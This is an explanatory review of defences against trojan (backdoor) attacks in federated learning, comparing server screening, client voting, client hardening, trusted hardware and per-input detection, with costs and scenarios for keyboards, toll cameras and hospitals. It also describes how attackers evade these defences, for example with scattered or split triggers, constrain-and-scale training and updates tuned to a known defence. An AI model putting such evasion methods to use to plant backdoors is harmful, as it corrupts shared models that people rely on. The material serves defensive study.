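A solid white square of 4 × 4 pixels on a black background has a total variation of 16, because only the 16 pixel edges along its border contribute. If the same 16 pixels are scattered so that none touch, the total variation is 64. Stickers resemble the square, while the noise in an honest model's gradients resembles the scattered pixels.

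The saving comes from the first three steps. With ten clean images and ten classes, DeTrigger computes 100 gradients per update each time it refines the candidates, which takes at most the equivalent of 300 forward passes. Neural Cleanse would take the equivalent of 288,000 forward passes for the same ten classes, using 300 steps per class and batches of 32.

### The baseline behind "251 times faster"

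The main experiments had 100 clients, 25 of them malicious. The server ran on a machine with an RTX 3090 and selected ten clients per round. The malicious clients stamped a small red square onto a quarter of their training images. For the timing test, the researchers selected 50 clients per round, half of them malicious, and averaged 100 runs.

| Method | Time relative to DeTrigger | Time for 50 updates |
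|---|---|---|
| Median | 4.56 times faster | 0.16 s |
| Trimmed mean | 2.94 times faster | 0.24 s |
| DeTrigger | – | 0.71 s |
| TABOR | 183 times slower | 130 s |
| Neural Cleanse | 251 times slower | 179 s |

The paper's headline figure therefore compares DeTrigger with Neural Cleanse, the slowest method tested. DeTrigger's lead would probably be smaller over K-Arm, which is much faster than Neural Cleanse but was not included in the test.

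DeTrigger takes about 14 milliseconds per update, which is still fast enough to run every round. If the time grows in proportion to the number of updates, screening ten updates per round would take about 0.14 seconds, or 14 seconds over 100 rounds. These times apply to a small network. Larger networks and more classes need more computation because DeTrigger builds a candidate trigger for every class of every client's model.

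DeTrigger's pruning reduced the attack's success by up to 98.9% across the datasets, with the largest reduction on CIFAR-100. The server needs about ten clean images. With only one, DeTrigger blocked about 60% of the attack. On larger images with a ResNet-18, the recovered triggers were less recognisable, but pruning still weakened the trojan.

All the tests used patches, in eight combinations of colour, shape and position. DeTrigger reconstructed patches of disconnected pixels less accurately, which suggests that an attacker could evade it by choosing a scattered trigger with a total variation high enough that the fourth step does not mark it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and propose adjusting the threshold. A looser threshold would send more models from honest clients to the trigger check, but the harm should be limited, because such models lost little of what they had learned when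 they were wrongly pruned. Triggers that warp the image or change its colours are a harder problem, since they leave no compact patch to find.

### Why DeTrigger keeps malicious updates

Discarding malicious updates can weaken an attack but also make the model less accurate on classes that the honest clients have no data for. Lee and colleagues tested this on the MNIST digits with ten clients. Five were malicious, and the honest ones had no images of the digits 7 to 9. With plain averaging, the attack succeeded 50.25% of the time and accuracy on the digits 7 to 9 was 90.07%. An ideal server that knew which clients were malicious and discarded all their updates reduced the attack's success to 2.02%, but accuracy on those digits fell to 37.53%.

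This case is extreme because half the clients were malicious, more than DeTrigger allows for, and they held nearly all the knowledge of three classes. Something similar could happen in a federation of ten hospitals if the compromised hospital is the only specialist centre for a rare disease. An attacker could even seek out rare data so that excluding its updates would make the model worse.

DeTrigger sets the parameters most responsible for the trojan to zero and keeps the rest of the update. On CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, the resulting models were more accurate on clean images than those of an ideal server that discarded every malicious update. However, the rest of a known attacker's update may still contain a trojan that the search did not find.

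Lian and colleagues give a reason to take that risk seriously. In a distributed attack, several malicious clients each train on one piece of a larger trigger. In the typical model attacked this way, the best single piece worked 86% as often as the full trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the full trigger. Removing the model's response to one piece may therefore leave its responses to the others intact. When the researchers repaired models with Neural Cleanse, trojans whose pieces lay in the corners of the image kept an attack success rate 23 percentage points higher than trojans with an undivided trigger. They conclude that testing with only the full trigger can make a defence look better than it is. DeTrigger's tests did not include this kind of split trigger, so its performance against one is unknown.

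### Comparing how the clients' models group images

Zhang and colleagues test whether the clients' models treat the same images as similar, without searching for a trigger or comparing parameters. A trojan tends to change which images a model treats as similar, even when the images are clean.

1. The server runs every client's model on 100 clean images of each class and records the output scores.
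2. For each model, it computes the distance between the outputs for every pair of images. The distances form a matrix.
3. It compares the matrices of every two clients. The distance between the clients is one minus the correlation of their matrices.
4. It calculates a "local outlier factor" for each client, which compares how closely other clients surround it with how closely they surround its neighbours. Honest clients score about 1, and the server flags clients above 1.5.
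5. It removes the flagged clients and repeats the fourth step until it finds no more.

Repeating the screening matters when there are several attackers, because they can be each other's neighbours and so look less isolated. If the clients' data differ greatly, a threshold of 1.5 can be too high, and the server lowers it when the remaining clients are still unusually far apart.

With ten classes, screening each update takes 1,000 forward passes and no gradients. The distance matrix covers 499,500 pairs of images, but each distance involves only ten scores. With 43 traffic-sign classes, the numbers rise to 4,300 passes and 9.2 million pairs, so the server might have to use fewer images per class.

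On machines with Titan Xp graphics cards, the check took 5.62 seconds per round for ten ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, or about nine minutes over 100 rounds. It took 9.06 seconds for an LSTM that sorts questions from Yahoo Answers. BaFFLe, a defence that tests the combined model for new errors, took 57.48 and 354.20 seconds on the same tasks. With 20 clients, the Yahoo check averaged about 24 seconds, more than two and a half times as long as with ten, although Zhang and colleagues write that the time grows in proportion to the number of clients. Two defences that compare parameters ran out of memory with 20 clients because they had to hold 20 copies of the model.

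The method detected malicious clients accurately, wrongly flagging 1.6% of honest clients and missing 0.6% of malicious ones on average across five image and text tasks with unevenly distributed data. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded an average of 1.8% of the time when 10% to 40% of clients were malicious. A competing detector that inspects updates for anomalies performed about as well with up to 20% malicious clients, but at 40% the attack succeeded 56.4% of the time.

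These conditions were easier than those in Dao and colleagues' benchmark. The clients' data differed less, and all ten clients took part in every round. The server also used early, attack-free rounds to learn how much honest clients normally differ. A federation of institutions might meet these conditions, but a federation of phones would not, and nobody has shown that the low error rates hold when these conditions aren't met.

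Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot evade the check without making the trojan useless, because a model that behaves like the honest ones would hardly contain a trojan. Their experiments do not settle this, because the stealthiest attack they tried kept its parameters close to those of honest updates, and their method does not examine parameters. An attacker would do better to keep the model's outputs on clean images similar to those of the current shared model.

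### Attackers between two defences

Fenaux and colleagues explain many of these failures by the distance between malicious and honest updates. Defences that compare updates, such as Krum and FLAME, work when this distance is large, while those that repair the combined model, such as briefly fine-tuning it on clean data at the server, work when the distance is small, because a weak trojan is easy to overwrite. An attacker who knows which defence the server uses can choose a distance that this defence handles badly.

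The researchers tested the idea against a worst-case attacker who knew the server's rule and all its settings, and saw every honest update before sending their own. The attack broke 13 existing defences with at most four malicious clients out of 20, and some with only one. It failed against combinations such as Krum or FLAME followed by fine-tuning.

Real attackers seldom know this much. A malicious phone normally cannot see what other phones send, so some of the 13 defences would work better in practice. The attacker's unusual knowledge also makes the success of the combinations more reassuring, since a defence that stops this attacker should also stop weaker ones.

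Fenaux and colleagues' standard fine-tuning set has 2,000 clean images, and one pass through it takes as much computation as 6,000 forward passes, compared with about one for Krum. The server can still finish in seconds, and the clients do no extra work, but fine-tuning needs far more clean data than the ten images DeTrigger can work with.

### When the server sees only the sum

Secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server, rules out most of these defences. Many systems use it because an update can reveal details of the data it was trained on. In the usual design, each pair of clients agrees on a secret list of random numbers, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. If Ann's value is 3, Ben's is 5 and their secret number is 10, the server receives 13 and −5. It can't work out either client's value from these figures, but they add up to the correct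 total of 8. Krum would be comparing random noise, and DeTrigger would have no individual client's model to test.

The server can still examine the combined model. At 624 seconds per scan, running Neural Cleanse once per round would take 17 hours over 100 rounds, compared with 173 hours for scanning ten updates per round. Fine-tuning also works on the combined model. By Fenaux and colleagues' reasoning, however, this leaves the server with only the defences against faint trojans. An attacker could send a scaled-up update, and the server could not see its size.

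Another option is to hide updates in small groups, so that a server with 1,000 clients receives 100 sums of ten updates each and applies Krum to the sums. Each client would have less privacy, since its update would be hidden among ten instead of 1,000. Attackers would also be harder to detect, because averaging ten updates shrinks one attacker's deviation to a tenth but shrinks the ordinary differences between honest clients only to about a third. Rejecting a group that contains an attacker would also discard the updates of up to nine honest clients.

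Cryptography can let servers compare updates they cannot read. The client splits its update into two random-looking parts that add up to the original and sends one part to each of two servers. The servers can add updates without communicating, but they have to exchange messages for every multiplication. Krum needs 504 million multiplications for ten ResNet-18 updates. A simple protocol that sends eight bytes in each direction per multiplication would send about 4 gigabytes each way per round, roughly nine times the size of the ten updates. Better protocols can reuse some of the messages. The median is harder to compute, because comparing two hidden numbers takes many exchanges. The two servers could also read a client's update by combining their parts.

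Alternatively, the client can prove that its update obeys a rule, such as a limit on length, without revealing the update. Zhang and colleagues mention one defence that combines such zero-knowledge proofs with splitting. The client has to produce the proof, so the phone still does some of the work that screening at the server was meant to avoid. A limit on length would stop scaled-up updates but not faint ones, which would be left to fine-tuning.

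Trusted execution environments avoid most of this extra computation. Clients encrypt their updates for a protected area of the server, which decrypts them, runs the screening and releases only the combined model. The arithmetic is the same as without encryption, so Krum still needs little computation. The protected area must have room for all the updates, or 45 gigabytes for 1,000 ResNet-18 models. DeTrigger would also need a graphics card with similar protection to keep its speed. CrowdGuard relies on such environments when clients inspect each other's models. Clients have to trust the hardware's manufacturer instead of the server's operator, and the current generation of this hardware has known security weaknesses.

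## Dividing the defence between clients and server

Screening updates at the server can protect every client at once, but the server never sees the inputs that clients classify, so it cannot help once a trojan has got past the screening. Comparing updates also cannot detect a trojan that was in the model before the first round, for instance because training started from a downloaded model. A client that checks its own inputs can catch both kinds of trojan, but it protects only itself, and owners of slow devices may have no protection.

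Using both screening and STRIP is safer than using either alone, but the benefit is smaller than would be expected from their separate error rates. Trojans that get past screening tend to be weak, and STRIP misses more triggered inputs when the trojan is weak.

Clients also have labelled data, which the server usually lacks. Several defences therefore have clients help protect the model during training, either by voting on whether a model looks trojaned or by training it to ignore triggers.

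### Voting on groups of updates

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Shielding Collaborative Learning*, have clients test one another's updates in small groups.

1. The server divides the updates into groups and averages each group into a "sub-model".
2. It sends each sub-model to several clients that did not contribute to it.
3. These clients run the sub-model on their own data and report, for each class, whether it classifies correctly. They answer only yes or no, so a liar cannot submit an enormous score.
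4. The server gives sub-models with bad reports less weight when it combines them.

If e clients test a sub-model and r of them report a problem, with r at least 1, the weight is

weight = 0.5 × max(0, 1 − 4(r − 1)²/(e − 2)²)

With ten testers, one report lowers a sub-model's weight to 0.5, three lower it to 0.375, and five remove the sub-model. With three testers, two reports are enough to remove it.

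In the experiments, the server selected 50 clients per round and averaged their updates into ten sub-models. Ten clients tested the sub-models, with three clients testing each one. The tests required 110.1 MB of communication per round for a 3.67 MB network and 190.2 MB for a 6.34 MB network, so each tester downloaded about 11 MB or 19 MB. Testing the 50 updates separately would have required five times as much communication.

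A dishonest tester can approve a poisoned sub-model. For a round with 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and three testers per sub-model, Zhao and colleagues put the chance that a poisoned sub-model goes only to malicious testers at 0.03%. With ten sub-models per round, this would happen about three times in 1,000 rounds. A single honest report helps because it halves the poisoned sub-model's weight, which cut the attack's success to about 15% in their tests. A dishonest tester can also report a clean sub-model, which halves the influence of a group of honest clients for that round.

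When clients hold different classes, they first tell the server which classes they have enough examples of, and the server assigns sub-models accordingly. This makes the tests more reliable but reveals something about each client's data.

The main weakness is that the clients measure only accuracy on clean data. Scaled-up updates damage that accuracy when the server averages them in a small group, but a subtler attack may not. *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) tested the scheme against "constrain-and-scale", an attack that penalises the malicious model during training for differing from an ordinary one. The trojan still worked on 100% of triggered inputs.

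Zhao and colleagues also left out pixel-pattern triggers, arguing that an attacker cannot alter an honest client's inputs. That may be true of a private keyboard, but an attacker can alter a camera's input by putting a sticker on a road sign.

### Voting on the combined model

*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) has clients test the model after the server combines their updates. The server never needs to see an individual update, so the method works with secure aggregation.

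1. The server sends the new model and the last 21 accepted models to ten randomly chosen clients.
2. Each client runs all 22 models on its own labelled images. For every class, it measures how many images the model wrongly moves out of the class and how many it wrongly moves in.
3. The client calculates how these errors changed from each model to the next. It votes to reject the new model if the latest change is an outlier.
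4. If at least five clients vote to reject, the server discards the new model and returns to the previous one.

The method assumes that a new trojan disturbs the errors of one or two classes, even on clean images. Andreina and colleagues tested this with one malicious client that trained the model to classify cars in front of a striped background as birds. On CIFAR-10, client voting with these settings caught every poisoned model and wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of clean ones.

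Each selected client downloads about 200 MB of models, at about 10 MB each. Andreina and colleagues expect compression to reduce the total to 20 MB. A client that takes part again soon needs only the models it has missed, but a phone that takes part once has to download them all.

Testing also takes more computation than training in this setup. A client with 500 images needs 11,000 forward passes to test 22 models, whereas training on the same images twice takes the equivalent of about 3,000. At 30 ms per pass, testing takes five and a half minutes and training takes one and a half, and the phone can do both overnight.

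Malicious voters make it hard to choose how many votes should be required to reject a model. Suppose three of the ten voters are malicious and rejection requires five votes. The server then rejects a trojaned model only if five of the seven honest voters notice the trojan. If the malicious voters instead vote against a clean model, two mistaken honest votes are enough to block it. Andreina and colleagues estimate that ten voters can include at most three malicious ones if half of the honest voters may judge wrongly.

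Rejecting the combined model also discards every honest update in that round, and the server does not learn which client caused the rejection. A malicious hospital that takes part in every round could therefore stop training by sending updates that the others are sure to reject.

The evidence on subtler attacks conflicts. When the attacker adjusted its update to pass the same test on its own data, Andreina and colleagues still detected at least 95% of the poisoned models. But Rieger and colleagues found that constrain-and-scale defeated BaFFLe, and the trojan worked on 80% of triggered inputs. They started the defence on a less mature model, whose errors probably still varied a lot between rounds. This may explain part of the difference.

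### Comparing hidden layers inside trusted hardware

CrowdGuard checks for changes inside each client's model. Even if an attacker preserves the predictions on clean images, the trojan has to alter some of the neurons that produce them.

Sending one client's model to the others could expose that client's data. CrowdGuard therefore runs the tests in trusted execution environments on both the clients and the server, so clients can test the models without being able to read them.

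1. Each client trains its model and sends it, encrypted, to the protected area of the server.
2. The server forwards all the models to protected areas on the clients.
3. Each client runs every model, and the current shared model, on its own data and records the outputs of all layers.
4. It measures how far each model's outputs have moved from those of the shared model, using its own model as the yardstick.
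5. It looks for a group of models that differ from the rest, removes them and repeats the search until no clear difference remains.
6. It sends the server a vote on every model. The server combines the votes, removes the rejected models and averages the others.

For the fourth step, let d be the distance between a tested model's outputs and the shared model's at one layer, and d₀ the same distance for the client's own model. The score is

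(d/d₀ − 1)²

with a minus sign if d is smaller than d₀. A model that has moved 10% further than the client's own scores 0.01, and one that has moved twice as far scores 1. Squaring thus makes large differences stand out. The client calculates the scores separately for each class and for two measures of distance, one of which responds to the direction of the outputs and the other to their size as well.

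The protected hardware guarantees that clients run the right program, but a malicious client can still feed it false data to produce a false vote. A simple majority would be fragile, because with nine malicious clients out of 20, two mistaken honest votes would give a trojaned model 11 votes to nine. The server instead sorts the clients' complete lists of votes into two clusters, discards the smaller cluster and adopts the most common list in the larger one. Malicious clients that all vote the opposite way from honest ones end up in the smaller cluster, but the method works only while most voters are honest.

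Rieger and colleagues timed the client's part with 20 models on a server with an Intel Xeon 5318S processor, two RTX A6000 graphics cards and 512 GB of memory, 128 GB of it protected. The test took an average of 29.5 seconds inside SGX, Intel's protected environment, 18.1 seconds on the same processor without protection, and 12.8 seconds with a graphics card running the models. Elsewhere, the paper gives an average of 25.5 seconds, which matches the SGX total without the four seconds for transmitting the models.

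Each client had 2,560 images, so running 20 models and the shared one on every image took 53,760 forward passes. At 30 ms per pass, a small device would need about 27 minutes per round. The method also has to hold 94,218 numbers per image, or about 377 kilobytes at four bytes each. Holding them for all the images at once would take almost a gigabyte of protected memory, although a client could process fewer images at a time.

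With 10 MB models, each of the 20 clients would download about 190 MB per round. With 1,000 clients, each would download about 10 GB. Rieger and colleagues designed CrowdGuard mainly for institutions and note that manufacturers restrict access to the protected environments in phones.

CrowdGuard correctly classified every model as malicious or honest in nearly all the experiments, including runs with 49 malicious clients out of 100 and one in which ten clients each held a different class. The exception was the first round of training an untrained model, when it accepted every model, but the trojan had no effect at that stage. Most of the tests used CIFAR-10, so the perfect scores may not carry over to medical images or text. CrowdGuard also measures changes relative to the shared model, so it would probably miss a trojan that the shared model already contained.

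### Training the model to resist triggers

*FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) leaves the malicious updates in the average and has honest clients train against them. Each honest client reconstructs possible triggers from the shared model, using the same kind of search as Neural Cleanse. It then stamps these triggers onto its own images and trains on them with the correct labels. For example, honest clients would train the model to classify a stop sign with a sticker as a stop sign, even if an attacker had trained it to classify that sign as a speed-limit sign.

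Searching every pair of classes in every round would take too much computation for the client. When the server first selects it, the client searches for one general trigger per target class and estimates which pairs of classes would benefit most from training against triggers. It saves the estimates for later rounds. If it has more than five images of each class in a pair, it trains against triggers in both directions. Otherwise, it uses only the direction for which it has images.

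At inference time, FLIP rejects any prediction whose confidence falls below a fixed threshold (0.4 for CIFAR-10). This check needs no extra forward pass because the model already produces the confidence.

The training takes much more work. Adding 64 stamped images to every batch of 64 doubles the ordinary computation, and the searches add more, depending on their length. For example, a client that trains five times on 500 images ordinarily does the equivalent of 7,500 forward passes. At the length used in the Neural Cleanse estimates, the initial search over ten classes would add the equivalent of 288,000. At 30 ms per pass, the ordinary training would take less than four minutes and the search 2.4 hours. A hospital can spread that work over many rounds by reusing the saved estimates, but a phone that trains only once would have to do the whole search for a single round.

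In the main experiments, four of the ten clients in each round were malicious and attacked repeatedly. The table compares FLIP with Krum, the strongest server rule on most of these tests. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Attack success: none / Krum / FLIP | Clean accuracy: none / Krum / FLIP |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% / 0.1% / 1.9% | 98.7% / 97.6% / 96.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% / 20.0% / 17.7% | 80.4% / 73.2% / 73.0% |
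| CIFAR-10 | 84.7% / 18.8% / 22.9% | 77.8% / 40.3% / 71.3% |

Zhang and colleagues write that all the existing defences fail against repeated attacks, but Krum did slightly better than FLIP on MNIST and about as well on Fashion-MNIST. FLIP's advantage is clearest on CIFAR-10, where Krum made the model nearly useless. Even there, FLIP lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, and the trojan still worked on more than one in five triggered inputs.

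The training and the threshold depend on each other. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 52.5% of the time with the training alone and 83.1% with the threshold alone. The training lowers the model's confidence on triggered inputs so the threshold can reject them. A higher threshold rejects more triggered inputs but also more clean ones. On MNIST, raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the attack's success rate from 1.9% to 0.9% but lowered accuracy from 96.6% to 88.9%.

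FLIP needs no votes and does not try to identify dishonest clients, who can skip the extra training. The defence therefore relies on enough honest clients doing it. Attackers who know the method can also reconstruct triggers and train on them with the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the attack's success rate to 14.0% but also cut the model's accuracy to 60.1%, so attackers could still damage the model.

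Zhang and colleagues prove that the training weakens a trojan if the reconstructed trigger is close enough to the real one. The proof covers a single-layer model with one honest client and one malicious client. A client cannot check whether the reconstruction is close enough because it does not have the real trigger. Zhang and colleagues tested only fixed patches and left reflections and other changing triggers to future work.

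### Neighbours without a central server

Some systems have no server. Each participant, called a node, trains its own model, exchanges it with a few neighbours and averages what it receives. In an experiment with 16 nodes, Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (*Your Neighbors Know*, 2026) found that one attacker could make the trojan work on an average of more than 60% of triggered inputs across the honest nodes, and more than 80% among the attacker's direct neighbours.

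The Argus defence combines trigger reconstruction with voting. Each node searches every model it receives for a trigger, using a version of DeTrigger's short search. If it finds one, it checks whether the sender's other neighbours found a similar pattern in the same model. It rejects the model only if enough of them did.

The comparison separates trojans from unusual data. A node that has mostly pictures of cats will send a model biased towards "cat", and its neighbours may flag that bias as a trojan. But the patterns they reconstruct will depend on their own images, so they will look different. If the model contains a real trojan, the neighbours should all recover roughly the same trigger. Argus compares the general shapes of the patterns, since the exact pixels may vary. It sets the similarity threshold by comparing random patterns, which takes a few seconds and needs no training data.

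Malicious neighbours can deny finding a trigger or confirm a false one. A node must therefore require more confirmations than the expected number of attackers, and it needs at least one more honest neighbour than expected attackers. A node first ignores a neighbour that it repeatedly catches misbehaving and later cuts it off permanently, after which it no longer has to check that neighbour's models.

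In tests on three image datasets, Argus reduced the attack's success rate from over 70% to below 7%. Accuracy stayed within five percentage points of an ideal defence given the attackers' identities. The searches use at most one image per class. With ten classes, calculating the initial gradients takes about as much computation as 270 forward passes per neighbour, and so does each later refinement. A small device with a few neighbours could run these searches far more easily than FLIP's longer one. But like DeTrigger, Argus looks mainly for compact patches, and it assumes that all attackers use the same trigger.

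### What each approach requires

| | Server screening | Client voting | Client hardening | Per-input detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The server | Selected clients, in computation and downloads | Honest clients that train | Every client that uses the model |
| How often | Every round | Every round | Whenever a client trains | Every prediction |
| Data needed | None for Krum or the median, clean images for some others | Testers' own data, labelled | Clients' own data, labelled | Usually some clean inputs |
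| Access needed | Individual updates | Sub-models, the combined model or every client's model | The shared model, with gradients | The model in use, sometimes only its outputs |
| Trojans often missed | Faint ones, and any present from the start | Those that barely change the tested behaviour, and any present from the start | Triggers that warp, blend or vary | Depends on the detector; STRIP misses source-class-specific ones |
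| Secure aggregation | Mostly incompatible without trusted hardware | BaFFLe works with it; CrowdGuard uses trusted hardware instead | Compatible | Compatible |

The 2019 voting scheme falls between these cases. The server needs only group averages, so secure aggregation within each group would be enough.

### A phone keyboard

A keyboard predicts the next word as its owner types, and the owner expects each suggestion immediately. Testing ten altered copies of the input for each prediction would add 20,000 forward passes a day for someone who types 2,000 words. Replacing words in the input, as STRIP does for text, would also change which next word is correct. A bad suggestion usually does little harm, since the owner can ignore it.

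It therefore makes sense for the server to do most of the defence work before it releases a model. A limit on the norm of each update, enforced in trusted hardware, stops a single phone from replacing the model. BaFFLe is a poor fit because most phones would have to download its whole history of models to cast one vote.

Phones could instead compare each candidate release with the current version while charging. One phone has too little text to judge thousands of possible words separately, but secure aggregation can add up the error counts from many phones. The server would have to limit each phone's contribution so that a few false reports could not decide the result. This test would catch a trojan that damages ordinary predictions, but not one that responds only to a rare phrase.

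### A roadside camera

Suppose a camera sorts vehicles into ten classes for a road toll. A lorry owner has a reason to get the lorry classified as a car, and can put a sticker on it. Checking inputs is more useful here than on a keyboard because the attacker controls what is in front of the camera. Trigger reconstruction also works best on triggers like printed stickers.

At ten frames a second, STRIP would need a hundred extra passes every second. In 48 minutes, it would use as many passes as one search over ten target classes. If one company runs all the cameras, its server can search each new version of the model once and send the result to the cameras. At 5,000 passes a second, the search would take about a minute, and testing all 90 pairs of source and target classes would take less than nine minutes. The cameras would then only have to compare inputs with any trigger the search found.

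False alarms limit the use of a more general detector on the camera. The camera classifies 864,000 frames a day, so a false rejection rate of 1% would produce 8,640 alarms. The operator could require several suspicious frames of the same vehicle before raising an alarm, and have a person check the saved pictures. That would remove isolated errors, but an unusual lorry may look suspicious in every frame. The search would miss a trojan that responds to a particular paint job instead of a small sticker, so some input checks remain useful if the camera has spare power.

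### A group of hospitals

Ten hospitals that train a model to classify scans make relatively few predictions. If one of them classifies 200 scans a day, even STRIP with 100 copies adds only 20,000 passes, which take about four seconds in total on a card that handles 5,000 a second. Errors can harm patients, and a doctor can usually wait a few seconds for a result. The hospital can therefore check every scan, provided that the detector works on medical images.

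CrowdGuard is also realistic here. At 29.5 seconds per round, 1,000 rounds would take each hospital just over eight hours. That measurement used 20 models, and ten hospitals would have fewer to test. Unlike BaFFLe, CrowdGuard also shows which hospital to exclude. However, all the hospitals would need suitable trusted hardware, and at least six would have to be honest.

The hardest case is a hospital that treats a disease the others rarely see. Its honest update will be an outlier under rules such as Krum, and the other hospitals have few scans on which to test it. CrowdGuard succeeded with ten clients that each held a different class, which is encouraging, but those clients classified everyday photographs rather than medical scans. Before excluding the hospital, the group could ask an independent expert to test the hospital's model on scans of that disease.
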